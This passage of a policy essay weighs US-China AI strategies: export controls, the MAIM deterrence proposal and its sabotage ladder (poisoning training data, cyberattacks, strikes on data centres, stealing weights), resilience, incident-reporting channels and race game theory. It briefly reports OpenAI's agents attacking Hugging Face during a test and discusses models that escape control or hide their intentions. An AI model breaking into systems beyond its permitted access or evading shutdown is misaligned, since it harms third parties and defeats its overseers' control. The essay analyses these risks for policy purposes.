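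Defenders of the controls can reply that rivals sign agreements they can check, whether or not they trust each other, and that giving up the chips first would leave Washington with less to offer. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) offers some evidence for this. It describes how BIS, after trade talks, suspended for a year in November 2025 a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The new rule didn't stop the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI. It also quotes an economist who thinks that stopping further controls is very important to China, which gives Washington something to bargain with.

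Export controls are useful in a negotiation only if the United States is prepared to relax them, and Congress is moving to tighten them. One pending bill would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, and another would require chips to report their location, which could also help to verify a treaty. Both parties now want tighter rules, and the Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Writing the controls into law would make it harder for a president to trade them for soybean purchases or tariff concessions, but it would also make it harder to trade them for a limit on dangerous AI.

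Aschenbrenner's bargain would also be hard for China to accept. If a decisive advantage is as dangerous as he says, a lead that protects the United States also endangers China. Beijing would have to rely on American guarantees just when Washington no longer needed to keep them. A government that expected to lose on those terms might sabotage the leader while it still could.

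## The case for deterrence and for riding out the transition

Some strategists expect sabotage of this kind whatever agreements governments sign, and want to make it a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state has little reason to seek sole control of superintelligence, because it should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

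Several researchers at RAND, an American think tank, believe such threats would make war more likely. They would rather the country prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings. A government can start either strategy without waiting for a treaty.

### Why a state would attack a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a country would act before a rival finished building a superintelligence. Suppose the United States were about to build one and China were not. The Americans might use it to develop weapons that cancelled out China's nuclear arsenal, or they might lose control of it, in which case China would suffer with everyone else.

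It would also have the means to act, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Frontier developers need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, they depend on a fragile chip supply chain, and most have lax security. The argument applies equally with the two countries reversed. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

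The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would find out what the rival was building, and then insiders or hackers might quietly corrupt its training data or weights. If that failed, open cyberattacks could disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. As a last resort against the project itself, the attacker could use missiles or bombs. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

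Hendrycks and colleagues predict this standoff and recommend ways to make it safer. They want states to tell one another what they would attack and how they would escalate. They also want data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and cyberattacks effective enough that states don't need missiles. States would need ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots, perhaps using AI systems to help with inspections. They should also avoid hardening their own projects too much, because a project that nobody can attack looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

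The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and companies would secure their model weights and build safeguards against misuse into their models. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

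Nonproliferation and deterrence conflict over how secure AI companies should be. To serve both, a company would have to keep criminals away from its weights without shutting out foreign intelligence services. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit supporters of MAIM. The range of security levels that would meet both goals is narrow, and it shrinks as AI gives ordinary criminals better hacking tools.

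### A line that both sides can see

To deter a rival, a state must be able to notice when the rival crosses a line, respond in time, make a believable threat and do lasting damage. Hendrycks's main candidate for that line is full recursive self-improvement by a large fleet of AIs, which he calls an "intelligence recursion".

David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, objects in the institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers approach this line gradually. AI takes over slightly more of the research each month, and no single step gives a rival an obvious reason to attack. A company can approach the line without trying to automate research, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research.

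Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make that estimate from outside, and the developer would have strong reason to mislead it.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the related argument that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its makers had found cheaper methods. An agency could also wrongly conclude that chips stockpiled for a national cloud service are part of a bid for superintelligence. Closer spying would reduce both errors, but spies who can see a rival's progress can usually also steal its methods, which speeds up the race.

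Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent doesn't need an exact line. Nobody has said precisely how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring retaliation, yet no rival has taken the grid down. States could begin with a vague warning about AI and clarify it through regular talks. This answers the complaint that the line is vague, but not that nobody can see when it is crossed. A state knows immediately when its power grid fails, but may not know when something has happened in a foreign laboratory it is watching.

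Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but he knows of no precedent for that kind of coercion. He would set the trigger for an attack earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which spies could monitor much more easily. But states would then be threatening to attack over things AI companies do every day, and deterrence would become a way to impose MIRI's halt without a treaty.

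### Enough time, and the nerve to use it

Estimates of how long a rival would have to respond differ greatly. Abecassis warns that a recursion could move too fast for a rival to identify it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Delaney points out that MAIM needs an intermediate pace, because a rival won't notice in time if progress is too fast, and the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking if it is too slow.

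Even a few months could be too short to escalate in steps, because an attacker that wants each step to serve as a warning has to wait for a response before taking the next. Arnold fears that neither side would wait. Each would know that the other might strike first, and a needless attack could seem less bad than permanent defeat.

The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American nuclear threat as proof that vague deterrents work. But if it protects the power grid, it may also protect American data centres, which would weaken MAIM.

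Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where each side can see an attack coming, knows who launched it and is confident that enough of its weapons will survive to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on preventing a project, not on retaliating, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They are right about the difference, but they also want early attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far, and a rival that can't identify the attacker won't know whose demands to meet. It may not even recognise a failed training run as an attack.

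For now, bombing a data centre in another nuclear power's territory is far outside normal behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has already set out options for a future in which China reaches AGI first, ranging from infiltration and cyberattack to bombing, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress.

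Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. If Beijing shares that view, it has little reason to risk war over an American training run.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, the outcome most likely to end in a major war. These are one researcher's guesses, and the steps affect one another, since China would be more willing to attack if it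 expected Washington to give in. But a strategy that fails dangerously about two times for every three it succeeds is justified only if the alternative is very bad.

### When the discovery comes late

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American project has automated its research and is six months from superintelligence. The developers have already stored copies of their latest weights at several sites. Suppose also that research slows in proportion to the chips destroyed and that nobody replaces them.

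| Attack | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers corrupt the current training run | Developers notice after two weeks and go back to a clean copy | About two weeks |
| A cyberweapon destroys 11% of the chips | Research continues on the other 89% | About three weeks |
| Missiles destroy a site with 60% of the chips | Research continues on the other 40% | Nine months |
| Spies steal the weights | China has the same model | None |

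The 11% is Abecassis's figure for the share of centrifuges within reach that the Stuxnet cyberweapon probably affected. Only the missile strike would cause the six-month delay that Delaney counts as success, and it is also the attack most likely to start a war. Even nine months is generous, because the government could requisition chips from other companies. There are dozens of large data centre sites with several different owners, as a reader objected in a comment on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's post announcing the paper.

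None of these attacks would remove the model that already exists. Developers could keep running it on the surviving chips, because using a model takes far less computing power than building its successor. Any ability it had to design cyberweapons would remain. Discovering the project earlier would help the attacker much more. With two years of work left, the same missile strike would add three years, though the Americans would then have plenty of time to replace their chips.

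Stealing the weights looks like the easiest option. A comment defending MAIM under the essay by Wildeford and Delaney counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The gap would narrow only partly, since China has about an eighth of the world's computing power and could run fewer copies of the model. Theft makes it less likely that one country dominates the other but more likely that somebody loses control, because two governments would be running a model that might be misaligned.

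Delaney suggests that China might sabotage an American model by hiding malicious code in it, or merely claim to have done so. If the code was there before the developers made their copies, every copy would contain it. The US armed forces would then hesitate to rely on the model until someone had checked it, but nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it pressed on after repeated warnings, its intentions would be clear. Abecassis has seen something like this in tabletop exercises, where the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both teams, but in these exercises it never halted AI development.

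Slowing the race has some value, but it isn't deterrence. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. A state therefore has little to lose by trying, and even less if copies of the weights would survive an attack. To deter it, the attacker has to threaten more than the project, which means threatening the broader hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain.

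MAIM also does not protect against accidents at home. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the attack was not part of a bid for world dominance that a rival might have deterred. Even if the threat of sabotage slowed both countries down, each would still need something like the testing and inspection that supporters of supervision want.

### Preparing to take the blow

Karl Mueller, who wrote RAND's critique of MAIM with Rehman and Michael Mazarr, has since proposed an alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

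They propose making the country's AI industry resilient enough that an attack couldn't cripple it. They also propose developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, so that no one could gain much by using the weapons. They draw on the Cold War, when some strategic developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

Mazarr describes a similar strategy in more detail. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, protect power and water systems, improve its intelligence and keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. He also wants Washington and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he admits that such promises would mean little at first. He argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back rather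 than on a standing threat to strike first.

The two strategies therefore give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave them exposed so that nobody can make a secret dash for superintelligence, while Mazarr would protect them so that nobody is tempted to attack. Which is safer depends on whether a lead in AI can become permanent. A protected data centre threatens no one if any lead is temporary, but if a lead can be permanent, a rival may be using that protection to build something its opponents can never counter.

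RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats the question as open, at least for the economy, and offers a framework for telling a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with long delays while people test discoveries and build factories. He is probably right that building factories will cause delays, but small steps can still open a wide gap if one country takes them faster. A country that starts six months ahead and then advances twice as fast as its rival will be 18 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace. Mazarr guards against this by insisting that the United States keep up. If China does the same, the two countries will still be racing, and his strategy does nothing to slow them.

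### Resilience as a way to compete

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience would also help a country that wants to win the AI competition, which he divides into five races: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world's AI market, to gain military power from AI, and to avoid a contest in cutting corners on safety.

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and safety devices can't prevent all of them. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

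Jackson therefore wants countries to judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country adopts advanced AI two years before another. Both gain 100 units a year from it, but the first loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, while the second, which prepared better, loses 10. Six years after the first country started, each has a net total of 360 units, and after that the second is ahead. This is why Jackson thinks a country can lose the sprint to AGI and still do better in the long run. Companies, utilities and local governments would have to do much of the preparation, as they did in civil defence and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

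The argument works only if the latecomer is still free to compete after six years. Jackson deliberately focuses on futures between radical abundance and human extinction, where accidents do serious damage but countries recover. If the leader could use its head start to disarm everyone else, endurance would not help. It would also do little against a superintelligence working against people, or a pathogen that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine.

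Within those limits, resilience measures such as better cybersecurity and spare hospital capacity would help under a halt, under a pacing law or with no agreement. The plan to disperse and conceal data centres, however, would make it harder for treaty inspectors to find chips. Backup sites and independent power supplies that keep AI running after a missile strike would also make it harder to switch off a model that had escaped its operators' control.

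## The case for limited cooperation between rivals

Governments that prepare to withstand each other's attacks still need to tell an attack from an accident. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and shut down a Chinese power station, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had sent it. Supporters of limited cooperation want the two governments to agree in advance to warn each other of serious AI incidents, keep AI away from the decision to use nuclear weapons, and share methods of testing dangerous models. The governments would still compete over everything else, including who builds the best models.

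War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals see what each other is doing, so that a misunderstanding is less likely to become a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union made several during the Cold War. A 1971 agreement required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, but it didn't require either to give up any warheads.

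Such measures are easier to accept than a halt or a pacing law because a government can want a warning without trusting its sender or sharing MIRI's view of alignment. They also do much less. The 2026 arrangements between the United States and China don't restrain either country's developers and include no enforcement or verification.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks on the risks of AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. Washington sent specialists in technology policy, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round. The Americans wanted to discuss safety separately from export controls, but Beijing saw the controls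 as a large part of the problem.

Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The understanding does not cover the systems that inform that decision. An AI could still detect an apparent missile attack in satellite data and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject it. But the understanding did give later negotiators wording that both governments had already accepted, and Xi used similar language about AI in general in 2026.

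Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After their first summit, in Beijing in May, the two countries set up a Board of Trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng established the AI dialogue during trade talks between 20 and 23 September and held a first session during the same talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

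Xi's state visit to Washington ended two days later. The governments then announced the dialogue and a planned channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

Unlike the Geneva delegations, Bessent and He already had a working relationship and something to trade. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end the AI dialogue too. Neither man commands nuclear forces. The armed forces have their own contacts, described in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). One working group discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters. It is unclear which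 of these groups, if any, would deal with AI in weapons.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, but made no major breakthrough. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

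### What the governments had agreed by early December

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September texts, each a few sentences long. Officials have since claimed more in speeches and interviews.

| Subject | Basis | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' published texts | Agenda, technical participants, whether it can produce commitments |
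| Incident channel | Both governments' published texts | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel, how soon a warning must follow |
| Nuclear weapons | The 2024 understanding | AI's role in early warning and in advising leaders |
| Other military uses | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting | Which decisions need a human, and how closely involved |
| Test methods | Bessent's expectation in a November speech | Which tests and which models |
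| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's account of the Shenzhen meeting | What the guardrails are |

The White House promised the next session of the dialogue "by November 2026", and China's State Council said it would take place in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the channel was still being set up when Bessent spoke about it in the second week of November. By early December it was unclear whether the session had taken place.

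The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence" and says that both leaders agreed to use the term, whereas the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The difference does little harm while the two governments are only exchanging views. But a treaty restricting "super intelligence" would need to define the term, because it could cover today's chatbots or only systems far beyond human ability.

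The governments also differ over what they want from the talks. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Beijing does reject a slowdown, but Xi wants countries to govern AI together. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

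The reports of an agreement on "minimum guardrails" came from an interview Trump gave NBC the same day. He said that he and Xi both thought such guardrails would be good but hadn't discussed what they would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting, carried by Global Times, mentions communication and human control but no guardrails. Washington had not published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the meeting. A day later, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That sounds more like a plan than a finished agreement. The presidents probably expressed a shared wish without committing to anything.

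On military AI, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions". The US-funded broadcaster VOA points out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks includes this. Taken literally, Bessent's wording would forbid the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, so Trump and Xi presumably meant something narrower. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

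### How an incident channel would work

A government can only pass on warnings it receives. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this, and bills that would have done so have stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. California and New York require companies to report to state officials. The White House Accord doesn't oblige companies to notify a regulator.

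Even a strict reporting rule only helps once the company has noticed the incident. In its technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which began on 11 July. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, like the one New York's law will impose from January, Washington might have heard on 23 July and Beijing later still. That is too slow for a crisis in which a government must decide within hours whether to retaliate. The channel would work better if the country under attack could use it to question the other government, which could then order its companies to check.

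The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but could overwhelm staff with minor reports and force companies to reveal failures they would rather keep private. The governments could use both thresholds, sending routine notices about break-ins and making urgent calls about serious harm.

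Each government also needs people who can respond to the other. Triolo would give this job to dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. In the United States, this could be CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, but its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no single equivalent. Delo describes oversight there as spread across the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and other agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of China's best experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

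Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The staff would need a direct route to them and permission to speak. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test calls would build that habit, though they wouldn't stop a leader from closing the line to show anger.

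The warning itself could be dangerous, because a government that explained exactly how its agent had broken into a network would give its rival a working method of attack and evidence of what American or Chinese models can do. Triolo says whether the channel lasts depends on how it protects sensitive information. A first notice could include the time, the affected systems, the internet addresses the agent used and whether the developer had stopped it. The other side could use that information to defend itself without seeing the model's weights or learning about an unpatched software flaw.

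Sisson separates research accidents from deliberate attacks, but a government could also use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. The recipient would have to compare the notice with its own network records and check whether the intrusion had ended. The channel would therefore be most useful when both sides want to avoid a fight, and would add little protection against a government that wanted one.

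Sharing test methods can also reveal secrets. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. If both used comparable tests, each could better interpret the other's claim that a model was safe. But the questions in a biological weapons test can reveal which steps matter in making such a weapon. The governments could share how to run a test, such as which tools the model gets and how many attempts it is allowed, while each wrote its own questions.

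### What China says it wants

Xi's most consistent public demand is that AI remain under human control, and he also wants governments to prevent its misuse. His other theme is access. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries build their own capacity, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

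China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports creating an international body within the UN framework. Such a body would give a say to countries without frontier developers, and many of these countries welcome China's cheap open-weight models. It would also reduce the influence of the United States, whose companies dominate frontier AI development.

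Beijing rejects a slowdown. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's September warnings fearmongering meant to preserve America's advantage. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that Washington is not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but that it insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific.

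A government that rejects a slowdown can still accept some limits. Delo reports that Beijing has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible restrictions on releasing the most advanced models. Such restrictions would conflict with Xi's promotion of open-source AI, but Beijing might resolve this by sharing ordinary models and holding back the strongest.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, proposes graded levels of risk and response instead of fixed red lines. A red line forbids one thing and doesn't cover near misses. In an invented example of a graded scale, an agent that broke into one foreign website might call for a notice through the channel, one that spread through several networks would call for joint technical work, and a threat to a power grid would involve the leaders.

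A scale of responses suits a technology that approaches dangerous abilities gradually, whereas gradual progress is a problem for MAIM's threshold for sabotage. It would also let the two governments practise on small incidents. However, each government could grade its own incidents leniently, and the scale doesn't define what nobody should build. Governments that share MIRI's fears would still want at least one fixed limit at the top of the scale.

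### The UN bodies and the institutions people propose

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Sisson is more hopeful that even a modest agreement could lay the groundwork for more, which any institution larger than a hotline would need.

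The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every member state. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can inspect a developer or give it orders. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

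The scientific panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research. Climate scientists can check one another's temperature records, but much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. Unless governments make developers disclose more, the panel will advise governments with less evidence than the companies have.

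Other proposals would create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders suggested one for superintelligence in 2023. The IAEA's inspectors measure a country's nuclear material and compare the result with what the country has declared. Uranium and plutonium are scarce and physical, and a thief can't copy them like a file of model weights. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but counting them doesn't show what they are computing.

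The IAEA also had an easier political task. It opened in 1957, and the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries without nuclear weapons took effect 13 years later, in 1970. As nuclear powers, the United States and China still choose which civilian facilities they open to it. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with these two countries, because they have the most advanced developers, and might have far less than 13 years to win their consent.

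A joint laboratory would have scientists from several countries work on AI together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. They needed an accelerator too expensive for most of them to build alone, and they wanted knowledge with little immediate commercial or military use. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. In AI, private companies can already pay for the machines and would lose money by publishing their best methods, and the two leading countries are military rivals. A joint laboratory could more plausibly work on safety techniques that both sides want everyone to use, such as ways to detect a model that hides its intentions. The most ambitious version would be the only place allowed to build frontier AI, so it would need something like MIRI's treaty to stop everyone else.

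The most demanding design would pool members' computing power in an international body. Members would run large training jobs on the shared chips and could collectively stop a job they considered dangerous. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production. The plan failed even though only one country had the bomb and governments controlled the little industry that existed. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspections and the loss of its veto while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Several powerful competitors and a huge private industry are developing AI, so its owners would have more to give up.

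The members would also have to decide how many votes it takes to use the switch. Suppose there are five members, and each has an independent 5% chance in any year of wanting to stop the machines for political reasons unrelated to safety. If one member could act alone, the chance of such a stoppage would be about 23% a year. Requiring three votes would cut it to about 0.1%, but then two governments that saw a real danger couldn't use the switch. Three other members could also shut down American and Chinese AI development against the wishes of both countries. Washington and Beijing would each probably insist on a veto, which would let either protect its own project from a shutdown, as it could on the council in MIRI's draft treaty.

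## Does competition rule out restraint?

Critics of a halt, a pacing law and most agreements with China make the same objection, that whoever slows down will lose to someone who doesn't. If that is always true, the details of these proposals hardly matter. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, identifies the assumptions behind this objection. Whether they hold depends on how far China would fall behind or catch up, and on what companies do when caution puts them at a disadvantage.

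### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

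Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the losers don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore try to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader prevents this by lowering its safety to Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

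The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams make a close second place more likely, and less enmity between teams makes winning less important. Knowing teams' capabilities is dangerous because a team can then tell when cutting safety would decide the race. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than taking risks, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and they are less likely to win against more rivals.

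These results depend on strong assumptions. The teams choose once and can't respond to one another. The race has a single finish line, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and no government or agreement constrains anyone.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the first of these assumptions and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about knowledge. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore helps when rivals have time to respond to what they learn, which is a reason to want evaluators inside companies.

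Profit alone is a weak reason for caution in this model. Two evenly matched firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing together only if

yearly risk from racing > (1 − g) × yearly profit growth at full speed

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development. If profits would grow by 30% a year at full speed and safety research moves half as fast as that, the firms should slow down only if racing carries a risk above roughly 15% a year. The 30% is invented, and a firm that cared about harm to other people would slow down sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh point out.

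### Two states with the same choice

A simpler game, with illustrative numbers, shows how the size of the danger changes what rival states should do. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −0.5, but both lose 5 if there is a disaster. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

With a 5% risk of disaster, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70. The same method gives the other results.

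| Outcome | Risk of 5% with one racer, 10% with two | Risk of 12% with one racer, 20% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| Only one races | 0.70 for the racer, −0.73 for the other | 0.28 for the racer, −1.04 for the other |
| Both race | −0.28 each | −0.80 each |

At the lower risks, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state that races gains 0.20 if its rival holds back and avoids a heavier loss if its rival races. Both states therefore race and end up worse off than if both had held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

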